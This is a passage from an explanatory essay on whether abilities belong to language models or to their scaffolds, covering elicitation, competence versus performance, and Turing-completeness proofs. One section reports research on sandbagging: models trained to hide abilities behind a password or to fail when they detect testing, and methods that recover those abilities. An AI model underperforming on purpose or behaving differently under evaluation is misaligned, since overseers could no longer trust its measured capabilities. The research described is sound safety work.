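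*Harness as a Language* (2026) concludes that developers should train models inside a minimal loop and let them learn to build their own tools and workflows. Its experiments show that prompts can bring out memory and self-improvement, which people usually credit to special scaffolds. But the loop has to be flexible enough. In these experiments, it lets the model refer to parts of its context without copying them and direct sub-agents by writing code, which is much more than a bare model has.

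Sutton's essay supports a narrower claim than some of its admirers make. It names learning and search as two general methods that keep improving with more computation. A scaffold that makes many attempts and picks the best is doing search, so the essay gives no reason to expect it to disappear. Breunig (2025) points out in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* that learning needs a clear measure of success. Much office work lacks the kind of clear measure that chess has, so hand-built structure may last longer there.

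There is also direct evidence that some structure still helps. When an engineer at Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games, the model alone produced games that did not respond to the controls. Adding agents for planning and testing made the result playable, at more than 20 times the cost. With Opus 4.6, the engineer could drop the rule that split the work into short stages, but kept the planner and the tester. Because Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, his lesson is compatible with scaffolds adding a great deal to any given year's models. Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, writes that betting on bigger models has been "genuinely a good bet" since 2017, but expects near-future language models to be what people now call scaffolds.

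### The predictions this view makes

If training sets the limit, the gains from improving any one model's scaffold should shrink and then stop, except where the scaffold adds new information or tools. A new model in a simple loop should soon overtake an old model in an elaborate one. Weak models should gain little from good scaffolds, because they have less capability to draw out. Developers who test a model carefully in several scaffolds before release should find most of what it can do, and should not be surprised years later by abilities they missed.

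These predictions matter because without them, no result could count against the view. Its supporters could explain any new scaffold's success by saying that the ability was already in the weights. To test the view, researchers would have to estimate a model's limit beforehand, perhaps by giving it many attempts in a plain loop or a little extra training, and then see whether later scaffolds exceed that limit.

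GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 without search, which seems to count against this view. A fair test would run both models in LATS, and this view predicts that GPT-4 would then be ahead again.

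## The view that ability belongs to the model and scaffold together

A third view rejects an assumption shared by the first two, that a model has a definite set of abilities of its own. According to this view, "the model can repair the program" is an incomplete claim because it leaves out the prompt, the tools, and the number of tokens and attempts. Once someone specifies these, a test can show whether the claim is true. Until then, there is no point in arguing over whether the model or the scaffold has the ability.

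Even a single model call needs software besides the weights. The weights only determine a score for each possible next token, so other software has to use those scores to choose a token, and stop at some point. Always taking the highest-scoring token can lead to a different answer from picking at random with higher scores favoured. Nobody has observed what a set of weights can do without such software.

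In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark score as a function of both the model and the scaffold, so it is undefined until both are specified. People read such scores as facts about the model, about the field's progress on a benchmark, or about the agent, meaning the model and scaffold together. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the last reading is well defined. The model receives only the part of the task's state that the scaffold puts into the prompt, and its next action depends on that part. They therefore want researchers to disclose the scaffold behind every score.

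The AutoGPT experiments by Yang and colleagues support this view. On ALFWorld, a small trained model's suggestions helped GPT-4 slightly but hurt GPT-3.5, so whether the suggestions help depends on the model receiving them. But Zhang and colleagues also claim that error recovery and coherence over long tasks belong to the scaffold, not the model. That claim goes further than the view requires, and the Pokémon comparison is evidence against it, since the newer Claude model made much better use of the same notes folder.

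### Four ways to multiply

A simple task shows what is at stake. Suppose a user asks for the product of two 20-digit numbers and gets the right answer in each of these set-ups:

| Set-up | What recognises the multiplication | What does the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One pass: the model gives the product at once, with no working | The model | The model |
| Written steps: the model writes out long multiplication, then the answer | The model | The model, using its own working |
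| Calculator: the model requests a tool call and reports the result | The model | The calculator |
| Interception: the scaffold searches each message for two numbers with a multiplication sign between them and computes the product | The scaffold | The scaffold |

The school method shows why one pass is hard. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. Column k of the calculation adds up the products of all pairs of digits whose positions sum to k:

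sₖ = sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k.

The answer's digit in column k is the last digit of sₖ + rₖ₋₁, where sₖ is the sum of the single-digit products in that column and rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right. The remaining digits are the carry to the next column. For 23 × 45, column 0 gives 15, so the digit is 5 and the carry is 1. Column 1 gives 12 + 10 + 1 = 23, so the digit is 3 and the carry is 2. Column 2 gives 8 + 2 = 10, so the answer is 1,035. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers requires 400 single-digit products, and the digit in column 19 depends on 210 of them. A model that answers immediately has nowhere to write down the carries.

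Whether a network can do this depends heavily on its training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to multiply four-digit numbers. When the training examples contained only questions and answers, the models got less than 1% right, even with 12 layers instead of 2. A two-layer model reached 100% when its examples included the working at first and the researchers then removed a few steps each round until only the answer remained. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reports a 12-layer transformer that multiplied 15-digit numbers directly after training on carefully chosen data. So a specially trained model might manage 20 digits in one pass, but a general-purpose model is unlikely to have had such training.

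Written steps make the task easier but require more text. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, for one idealised class of transformers, the length of the written steps must grow at least in proportion to the number of digits. This is compatible with the 15-digit result because the proof concerns numbers of unlimited length.

The user sees the same digits in all four set-ups. Bai and colleagues point out that some commercial models may be using a tool to multiply long numbers, so a correct answer does not show that the model itself can multiply.

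### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student may perform well without being competent by cheating, or fail despite being competent because of nerves. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define both terms so that they apply to machines. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but take its failures at face value.

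Millière and Rathkopf describe three sorts of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail:

- The test may demand an unrelated skill. Asked which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, a model has to make a judgement and report it. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences often reveals a better grasp of grammar.
- The model may have too little room to compute, like a student who cannot solve a problem mentally but can with pen and paper.
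- Another process inside the network may interfere. Networks that have learned a general method for a kind of addition can still give wrong answers because of examples they memorised earlier.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model may fail a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because it cannot produce the required answer format. Vicuna's score of zero on WebShop may have been this kind of failure. In such cases, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, and one failed item as only an observation.

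On this account, a model that fails to multiply in one pass but succeeds with written steps already had the ability and lacked only room to compute. Whether a model that uses a calculator counts as competent depends on what is being tested. Millière and Rathkopf discuss letter puzzles that use a shuffled alphabet, which a model may fail because it cannot count positions reliably without running a program. The puzzles don't test counting, so a tool that counts removes an obstacle. If the test is of multiplication, a calculator replaces the skill being tested, and interception is comparable to a student cheating.

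The weak point is the phrase "ideal conditions", because the choice of conditions determines which models count as competent at multiplication. Every model that uses a calculator counts if calculators are allowed, but hardly any model does if written steps are excluded.

### Trying and succeeding

Some philosophers adapt the older idea that a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. To avoid assuming that models literally try, they ask whether a model's output is best explained as aimed at the task. A model has an ability if, in at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained that way. These conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing tokens and the rest of the scaffold.

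Researchers can check which task a model is performing by changing the input. If the model is multiplying, changing one digit should change its answer, but writing "times" instead of "×" should not. A model that reliably responds this way when it writes out its steps has the ability, even if it fails when it answers in one pass, because having an ability only requires succeeding under one set of conditions.

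As another check on the calculator case, researchers could secretly alter the calculator so that it returns wrong products. If the model reports them, its output was aimed at passing the problem to a calculator, which is a different and more modest ability than multiplying. With interception, the answer stays the same even if researchers swap the model for any other or remove it.

Supporters of this account also have to decide where the model ends and the background begins, and they treat that boundary as a convention. Whatever evaluators keep the same in every test may as well count as part of the model, and whatever they vary is background. By this convention, a developer who always runs a model with the same elaborate scaffold has, in effect, built a new model. This comes close to the third view, since whether the model can do a task depends on what the person asking holds fixed.

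### Tools as part of a mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some tools are literally part of their user's mind. Their main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as someone else would remember it. They argue that a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when it happens outside. They limit this claim to tools like Otto's notebook, which he always carries, consults easily and trusts without checking, and whose entries he accepted when he wrote them down.

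The text file that holds a Smallville agent's memories works much like Otto's notebook. So do the written steps of a long multiplication, and Clark and Chalmers themselves use the example of long multiplication with pen and paper. A calculator comes close if it is available in every call and the model relies on its results. If two companies build products on the same weights and only one includes a calculator, that company's agent can multiply and the other's may be unable to. Interception is not like the notebook, because the model never consults anything.

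The standard objection, which the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pressed, is that being coupled to a thinking system does not make something part of that system. A mathematician may be unable to finish a proof without a pencil, but the pencil takes no part in the thinking. Likewise, a reliable connection between a model and a calculator shows that the calculator affects the answer, but not that it is part of what has the ability. Defenders of the extended mind agree that a connection alone is not enough, and reply that their argument rests on the role the notebook plays in Otto's life.

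Much of this dispute doesn't need to be resolved for scaffolds. A user who needs the product wants to know whether the model and calculator together will compute it, and Adams and Aizawa could agree that they will. The objection matters more to someone predicting what the model will do with a different scaffold, because they need to know which part of the work the model was doing.

### Three tests for a scaffold

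These accounts suggest three questions that researchers can ask about a particular scaffold without first agreeing on a definition of ability.

*Does the scaffold carry information about the solution?* *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) says that a model has a capability if it shows it with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. A reasonable prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary if the task is to translate single French words. By this standard, interception supplies the entire solution, and a calculator supplies all of the arithmetic. A prompt can also supply part of the solution. *Faith and Fate* (2023) gave models a worked multiplication of 35 by 90, which contains the method but not the answer to the next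 problem. In the checkout example, the scaffold gave the model the evidence but not the diagnosis.

One test is whether the scaffold helps with many tasks or only one. The author of a plain loop with a shell cannot have included solutions to thousands of tasks that nobody had yet thought of. If the loop helps with all of them, most of the skill specific to each must come from elsewhere. Intercepting multiplication problems helps only with multiplication. Agentless is in between, because it sets the order of the steps for one type of job, repairing software. Breadth is weaker evidence than the absence of information, since a search engine helps with many tasks because it contains many solutions.

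One test is whether light fine-tuning produces the same ability without the scaffold. A handful of examples can hardly teach a difficult skill from nothing, so if a model needs only that much training to work without the scaffold, nearly everything required was already in its weights. Suppose researchers take away the calculator and train the model on a few worked multiplications. If it can then multiply other 20-digit numbers in writing, the calculator mainly saved steps. Researchers should let the model write out its working, because Bai and colleagues' results suggest that even extensive training on bare answers may not teach a network to multiply in one pass.

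### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

The fine-tuning test is useful only if light training brings out abilities that a model already has. To check this, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they know. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the programming task, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

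Very little training was enough to recover hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one group of subjects often restored performance on others.

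An ability hidden by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to recover, so Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to hide an ability, using a toy task in which the network applies a series of simple functions. These networks also recovered the ability, but needed two to four times as many examples. The quality of the examples mattered more. Training on demonstrations from a weaker model did not fully restore performance. When the researchers could only reward correct answers, without demonstrations, they recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model gave too few correct answers to reward.

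Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered hidden abilities without changing any weights. They worked on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers during a call. By comparing activations when the model answers honestly and when it underperforms, they find a direction v along which the two differ. They then replace the activation h with

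h − (h · v)v + t*v,

where t* is the typical value along v in the honest state. The formula removes the current value along v and inserts the honest one. In eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice science questions. The inserted value is the same for every question, so it cannot contain any answers. Changing a random direction instead recovered nothing.

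In one of the smaller models, accuracy stayed low until the value along v had moved about 60% of the way from its locked level to its honest level, then rose sharply. Le and colleagues had similar success with a model trained through reinforcement learning to fail when a prompt suggested it was being tested. The model answered 85% of questions correctly without that cue and 4% with it, and the method recovered 99% of the difference.

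The fine-tuning test is inconclusive whether or not performance improves. Le and colleagues' method failed on models with a different kind of lock, which disrupts the activations again at every step, so failing to recover an ability does not prove that it is absent. A gain can also be misleading. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that one demonstration restored full performance in models trained to underperform, but that some honest models also gained about 10 points. In all these experiments, a prompt could bring out the hidden ability, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their method does not measure what tools or scaffolds add. If a scaffolded model still outperforms the bare model after the bare model is lightly trained, the scaffold may be adding something, or the training may have been too light.

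### Describing a model after its release

Critics can object that, under this view, nobody can say what a released model makes possible. Once the weights are public, people can put them in any scaffold, including ones not yet designed. If abilities belong only to complete systems, a developer could truthfully say that the model itself has no dangerous abilities, whatever people later do with it. Crediting the model with everything that some scaffold lets it do is just as useless, because with an intercepting scaffold, every model "makes possible" the multiplication of 20-digit numbers, even one that produces random text.

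The reply is that a property can depend on conditions and still be a property of one thing. Sugar is soluble even when it is in a jar, because "soluble" describes what happens when someone puts it in water. In the same way, a developer can report the highest value of B(M, H) across a stated range of scaffolds, with limits on cost and on how much of the solution a scaffold may contain. To find out what the release adds, evaluators can put a model M₀ that is already available into the same scaffolds and measure

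B(M, H) − B(M₀, H).

This difference is zero for interception, so the release does not affect multiplication in that case. It may be large for a plain loop with a shell, even though both models use the same loop.

A developer also can't avoid responsibility for a model's harmful abilities by citing the system around it. If a company runs a model behind a filter that blocks every harmful answer, the filtered product lacks the harmful ability. But the model would still show that ability without the filter, and anyone who obtains the weights can run it that way.

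The reply works less well for scaffolds that do not exist yet. The best score across known scaffolds is a lower limit on what people will be able to do with the weights. To give an upper limit, a developer would have to know how much any future scaffold could add.

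## What the proofs of computational universality show

Computer scientists have proved that a fixed language model can carry out any algorithm if the software around it supplies unlimited memory. In one sense, then, they already know how much a future scaffold could add, and the result seems to support the view that scaffolds create abilities. But later proofs reach the same result without a separate memory, and even with untrained networks. A proof from September 2026 appears to contradict them. The implications for real agents depend on what each proof assumes.

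### Automata, Turing machines and universality

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. Its only memory is its current state. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again.

This limits what an automaton can do. Suppose it has to check whether two strings of letters, arriving one after the other, are the same. When the first string ends, the automaton must be in a different state for every string it could have read, or it will later treat two different strings alike. Strings can have any length, so there are infinitely many of them, and no fixed number of states is enough.

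In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine without this limit. A Turing machine also has a fixed number of states, but it has a tape as well, an endless row of cells that each hold a symbol. A head sits over one cell. At each step, the machine looks up its state q and the symbol σ under the head in a table f:

f(q, σ) = (σ′, m, q′).

The machine writes σ′ in the cell, moves the head one cell left (m = −1) or right (m = +1), and goes into state q′. It stops at certain combinations of state and symbol. To compare two strings, it can go back and forth between them, marking off one letter at a time.

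Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can carry out the steps of any other Turing machine when given its description on their tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, every algorithm has a Turing machine that can run it, so a universal machine can run every algorithm. A system that can imitate a universal machine is computationally universal, or Turing complete. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this is not hard to achieve. Most general-purpose programming languages are Turing complete. No physical computer is strictly Turing complete, because none has unlimited memory.

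### A language model as a processor

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) begins with the limits of a model on its own. A model with fixed weights that always outputs the most likely token is a finite automaton, because its context window holds a limited number of tokens. With a window of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^20,480 possible prompts, and each always produces the same output.

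Schuurmans then gave Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a version of Google's PaLM trained to follow instructions, an external memory without changing the model's weights. The memory is a list of names with a value stored under each, and it can grow without limit. The design copies that of an ordinary computer, with the model as the processor and prompts as the instructions, stored in the same memory as the data.

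One memory entry, called op, holds the next prompt. A short program fills in any placeholders in this prompt with values from memory and sends the result to the model. It then searches the model's output for assignments, such as x="1", and stores them. One of these assignments puts a new prompt into op, and the cycle repeats until op contains the word "halt".

If this program could perform any computation, it could run every algorithm by itself, and the proof would show nothing about the model. Schuurmans therefore restricted it to simple operations that a finite automaton can perform: matching and replacing pieces of text, and adding or subtracting one. Neither the program nor the model can run every algorithm alone, so if the whole system can, the added capability must come from the memory.

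The system simulates U15,2, a small universal Turing machine that Neary and Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states, named A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state. Numbered memory entries serve as the tape cells, and an entry called i holds the head's position.

Suppose that U15,2 is in state A, the head is over cell 42, and that cell contains 0. The table gives f(A, 0) = (0, +1, B), so the machine should write 0, move right and go into state B. The system does this as follows:

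1. The op entry holds the prompt for state A. After some solved examples, this prompt gives a default result (write 0, move right, go to B) and an exception (if the current symbol is 1, write 1, move right, stay in A). The program looks up i and finds 42, looks up cell 42 and finds 0, and puts this 0 into the prompt. The condition for the exception now reads "if 0==1".
2. The model receives the prompt. The condition is false, so the correct output is the default result, which in the system's notation is `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`.
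3. The program replaces %[B] with the full text of the prompt for state B, and %[i] with 42. It stores the new prompt under op, stores 0 in cell 42, and raises i to 43.

The system is now in state B with its head over cell 43. If that cell also contains 0, the next step is f(B, 0) = (1, +1, C).

If the memory matches the state, tape and head position of U15,2 before a cycle, and the model's output is correct, the memory still matches afterwards. The imitation is therefore exact for any number of steps, as long as the model responds correctly to every prompt it can receive. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but state F needs only one prompt because the machine does the same thing there whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 possible prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model's output was correct each time.

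Working prompts were hard to find. Schuurmans calls the model's behaviour "brittle" and reports that some other large models failed. The prompts had to be very terse. The model could not reliably handle instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so each prompt has a default and a single exception. Schuurmans could not get the model to simulate a universal machine with only six states because each state needed three conditions in a row.

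The model does very little here. Each prompt states both possible results, and the model only has to pick one, which a line of ordinary code could also do. The prompts contain the whole table for U15,2, so the scaffold carries nearly all the information about the solution. The proof shows that an existing model can serve as the processor of a universal computer, but not that the model could come up with any of the programs such a computer might run.

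### Doing without a separate memory

The text matching also bothered Schuurmans because it did work that the model might have done. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) replaces both the text matching and the memory with a modified form of ordinary text generation. Normally, software adds each new token directly after the text the model has just read. In the modified version, the text can be much longer than the model's window. The model reads a piece at the beginning, the software adds the output at the far end, and the window moves forward one symbol.

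This procedure is equivalent to a Lag system, a simple model of computation from 1963. Each rule in a Lag system matches the first few symbols of a string, deletes the first one and adds symbols to the end. With the rule ab → x, for example, the string abc becomes bcx. Symbols copied to the end later return to the front, so the string can work as a memory.

Schuurmans and colleagues translated U15,2 into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Each rule applies to a pair of symbols. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro all the rules in a system prompt, a fixed text that comes first in every call. They then checked that the model applied every rule correctly.

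Most of the rules add one symbol to the string, but 16 of them add two, and the proof would fail without those 16. If every rule deleted one symbol and added one, the string could never grow, so the system would have no more memory than its input took up. A Turing machine with this restriction, called a linear bounded automaton, cannot do everything an unrestricted machine can.

Computational universality does not require a good language model. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that a 4-gram model can imitate any Turing machine in the same way. A 4-gram model is only a table that predicts the next symbol from the previous three, a technique much older than neural language models.

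The method is also extremely slow. Each rule depends on a symbol and its right-hand neighbour, so information passes left much more easily than right. According to the formulas in the proof, with a string of n symbols, moving the imitated head one cell left takes 2n calls to the model, and moving it one cell right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, a move left takes 200 calls and a move right takes 980,400.

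### Random networks and programmability

The 2024 paper ends with an "admittedly extreme" conjecture that a network with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer already, and that training on human text only makes its behaviour understandable to people. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) tested this idea.

They first repeated the earlier result with a shorter list of 1,857 rules for 249 symbols. Google had retired the Gemini model used in the earlier proof, so outsiders could no longer check that proof. This time they used a Llama 4 model, whose weights Meta has published. An automated search tried different system prompts, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback, until it found one with which the model applied all 1,857 rules correctly.

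An untrained network cannot follow a prompt, so Lewandowski and colleagues trained two other networks to translate for it. One turned each symbol into an input code for the untrained network, and the other turned the untrained network's output back into a symbol. The untrained network's random weights never changed. The researchers tested three types of network, including the attention networks that language models are based on, with 30 sets of random weights for each. With codes of 64 numbers per symbol, every one of these networks carried out all 1,857 rules.

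Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's programmability, or "the ease of finding a suitable prompt", but does not increase its expressive power, the range of computations it can perform. People can direct Llama 4 in English, whereas they can direct a random network only through a specially learned code. Many researchers have reported that language models cannot plan or reason. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that those failures do not come from any inherent limit on what the models can compute, because a prompt that produces the right behaviour must exist.

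The learned code makes the result about random networks less surprising than it sounds. The code handles one symbol at a time, so it cannot apply a two-symbol rule by itself, and the random network does combine the symbols. But the researchers fitted the code to all 1,857 rules, so the code supplied information about the rules, just as the system prompt did for Llama 4.

Programmability may also be hard to improve. In *Language Models and Computation*, a talk on the same research, Schuurmans (2025) warned that post-training meant to make a model easier to direct "faces severe computational limits".

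### A proof that a single transformer is not enough

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that a single transformer with fixed weights and finite precision is not Turing complete, even if it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Finite precision means the network stores each number with a fixed number of digits, as all real models do.

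The main example is arithmetic. In the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, every additional "+ 1" changes the answer. As the sum gets longer, the values that the network uses to mark each token's position begin to repeat, and the weight it gives to any one token can become so small that it rounds to zero. Beyond some length, the network can no longer give a different answer for every sum. The proof covers any task in which repeating part of the input keeps changing the correct output.

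Unlimited precision would help only partly. Qiao and colleagues show that in a transformer with L layers, changing one token of an input of length n, other than the last, alters the network's final values by at most a constant times

(ln n)^(L−1) / n.

The effect of changing one input digit on a transformer's output shrinks towards zero as the input grows. A transformer that must favour the correct token by a fixed margin will therefore fail on long inputs when changing one digit changes the answer. It is still unknown whether an infinitely precise transformer could be universal without such a margin.

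An agent does not have this problem. Qiao and colleagues define an agent as a loop with a memory, one model call to choose the next action, another to carry it out, and a few simple tools for moving text in and out of the memory. They prove that for every Turing machine there is such an agent that produces the same outputs, even though its transformers have finite precision. Each pass through the loop carries out one step of the machine. They construct the weights for the proof, whereas Schuurmans used an existing model.

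They also tested existing models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with one to 30 operations. A single model could reason in writing but had to answer in one response. In the agent, one call chose the next operation, another calculated it, and a tool then replaced the operation with its result. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on mistakes. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent's accuracy exceeded the single model's by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air.

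Accuracy with GLM-4.5-Air rose from 73% to 83% over all the expressions. Mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but the agent had 90 failures from cut-off or badly formatted output, compared with 11 for the single model. On short expressions, the agent did no better than the single model and sometimes worse.

This experiment does not test the theorem, since an expression with 30 operations easily fits into a context window. It is more useful as evidence on scaffolds that bring in no new facts. Splitting up the work helped these models even though the scaffold could not calculate anything. The scaffold did, however, impose a sound method for arithmetic. All three models were also far from the frontier by the time of the experiment, and a stronger model might have needed less help.

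### What moves the window

In the 2024 paper, Schuurmans and colleagues describe their language model as "unaided", while Qiao and colleagues prove that a single transformer is not enough. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems. Qiao and colleagues feed the whole input into the transformer, however long it is. In the Lag system, the transformer receives at most the system prompt and two symbols at a time. Other software stores the long string, moves the window along it and appends each output to the end.

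Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the Turing completeness of transformers, give this software a place in the theory. They represent a running model as a triple (T, D, C). T is a transformer with fixed weights, a fixed window and fixed precision, and D is the rule for choosing each token. C is the context manager, which selects the text that goes into the window at each step and keeps track of everything outside it. What the whole system can compute depends heavily on C:

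| What the context manager does | What the system can compute, with a suitable transformer |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary | No more than a finite automaton can |
| Moves the window along a string and adds one symbol per step | As much as a Turing machine whose tape is limited in proportion to its input |
| Does the same, but can add two symbols in a step | Anything a Turing machine can |
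| Reads from and writes to an unlimited memory | Anything a Turing machine can |
| Runs Python programs | Anything a Turing machine can, whatever the transformer |

Summaries are weak for the same reason that a finite automaton cannot compare two strings. A summary has a maximum length, so some different histories must produce the same summary, and the system then treats them alike. Cui and colleagues mention Codex's compaction command as an example of summarization. An agent with only compaction could not check whether two files of unlimited length were identical. Codex also has a shell, which puts it in the last row of the table.

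The universality belongs to the model and a small scaffold together, so "intrinsic" is a misleading word for it. The scaffold is the context manager, which fits the definition used so far because it prepares the model's input and handles its output. Lewandowski and colleagues could object that every language model needs software to add tokens to the text, and that theirs works exactly like the usual kind as long as everything fits into the window. But universality makes a difference only when the text does not fit. Ordinary generation then ignores the beginning of the text, whereas the Lag version keeps it and comes back to it. They also point out that they use no external memory beyond the string itself, but that string is already a memory outside the model, and it can grow without limit.

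Cui and colleagues find a similar problem in many other papers that call transformers Turing complete. Those proofs let the window or the precision grow with the input, so they describe a different model for each input length. Similarly, larger electronic circuits can add longer numbers, but their existence does not make any single circuit universal.

### How far written reasoning extends a single call

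Proofs about growing families of models still help measure how much a transformer gains from writing out its reasoning. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) studies how this gain depends on t(n), the number of tokens a transformer writes before answering an input of length n.

If the transformer answers immediately, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of simple components can solve with the same number of layers however long the input is. The transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so it can do many steps in parallel but only a few in sequence. Unless some widely believed conjectures are false, it cannot simulate every finite automaton on long inputs, or always determine whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one place to another.

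Written steps remove these limits, depending on how many there are:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, the transformer gains very little.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can imitate any finite automaton, because it can write down the new state after each symbol.
- If it grows with n², the transformer can also solve the problem of the one-way streets.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists usually treat as efficiently solvable.

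The main step in the proof shows that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal prove this for a slightly modified transformer whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports Li and colleagues' finding that written steps also help when precision is finite, because they let a transformer with few layers solve sequential problems that would otherwise need many more layers. All these proofs require a context window that holds every step, but real windows have a fixed size. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example.

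These results somewhat weaken the case for scaffolds. A model can write out its reasoning within a single call, while the software only adds each token to the text as usual. Much of the theoretical gain is therefore available without tools, and in theory the model needs outside memory only to continue past its context window. This fits Noam Brown's observation that reasoning models made some elaborate scaffolds unnecessary.

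### From any algorithm to a particular task

In these proofs, a scaffold with outside memory adds something that the weights cannot contain. Training cannot enable a model with a limited window to compare two texts of arbitrary length, because a larger window only raises the limit. A simple outside memory removes it. But this difference concerns unlimited inputs, and real tasks are finite. Any two actual texts would fit into a large enough window, and an agent's disk has limits too. In practice, outside memory has the more modest benefit of letting an agent work on a collection of files that is too big for its model's window.

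Universality does not help predict which tasks an agent will succeed at, because nearly every programming language has it, as do random networks and 4-gram tables, given the right code or the right table. It cannot explain why AutoGPT did so much better with GPT-4 than with Vicuna. It also cannot show that a scaffold would enable a model to do something dangerous, since an ordinary laptop can also run any algorithm that fits in its memory.

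A system that can run any program still has to get the program from somewhere. Suppose someone wanted a random network to repair the online shop's checkout. They would first have to supply an algorithm for repairing programs, and the best such algorithms today are trained language models. They could write Llama 4's weights into the network's string, with instructions for calculating Llama 4's output from them. In principle, the network would then repair the checkout, though it would take an absurdly long time. Few people would say that the random network had been able to repair programs all along, because the skill came from Llama 4's training.

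The same reasoning applies to the claim that a suitable prompt always exists. A prompt that contains a complete algorithm for the task is not "reasonable" in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, because it supplies the capability. Universality guarantees that some prompt exists, but that prompt may not be reasonable, and the computation may not finish in a useful amount of time. Lewandowski and colleagues accept that computational complexity limits what people can get a model to do in practice. Cui and colleagues add that Turing completeness leaves open whether a model can learn a solution or "robustly use" it.

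If training mainly adds programmability, then the dispute about scaffolds is largely about programmability too. When people ask whether a model can repair software, they want to know whether it will do so after a short request, which a random network will not. A scaffold might make this behaviour easier to get, but only experiments can show by how much.

The proofs also assume that the model never makes a mistake, however many steps the computation takes. Schuurmans could make sure of this by checking all 29 prompts beforehand. A coding agent's developers cannot check every prompt, because the prompts contain test results and program files that nobody has seen in advance, so some of the agent's steps will be wrong.

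## Whether a scaffold can stop errors from compounding

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If mistakes at different steps are independent of each other, the agent completes n steps with probability

pⁿ.

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, its chance of finishing without an error is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. By this reasoning, any model that sometimes makes mistakes would almost always fail at long enough tasks.

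The formula is less discouraging if we ask how long a task the agent can finish half the time. Setting pⁿ to one half gives

n = ln(1/2) / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p).

Here 1 − p is the per-step error rate, the chance that the agent makes a mistake at one step and does not correct it. Cutting this rate tenfold lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long. An agent that is right 99% of the time has even odds of completing a 69-step task, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has even odds of completing a 693-step task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that this improvement would raise the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point.

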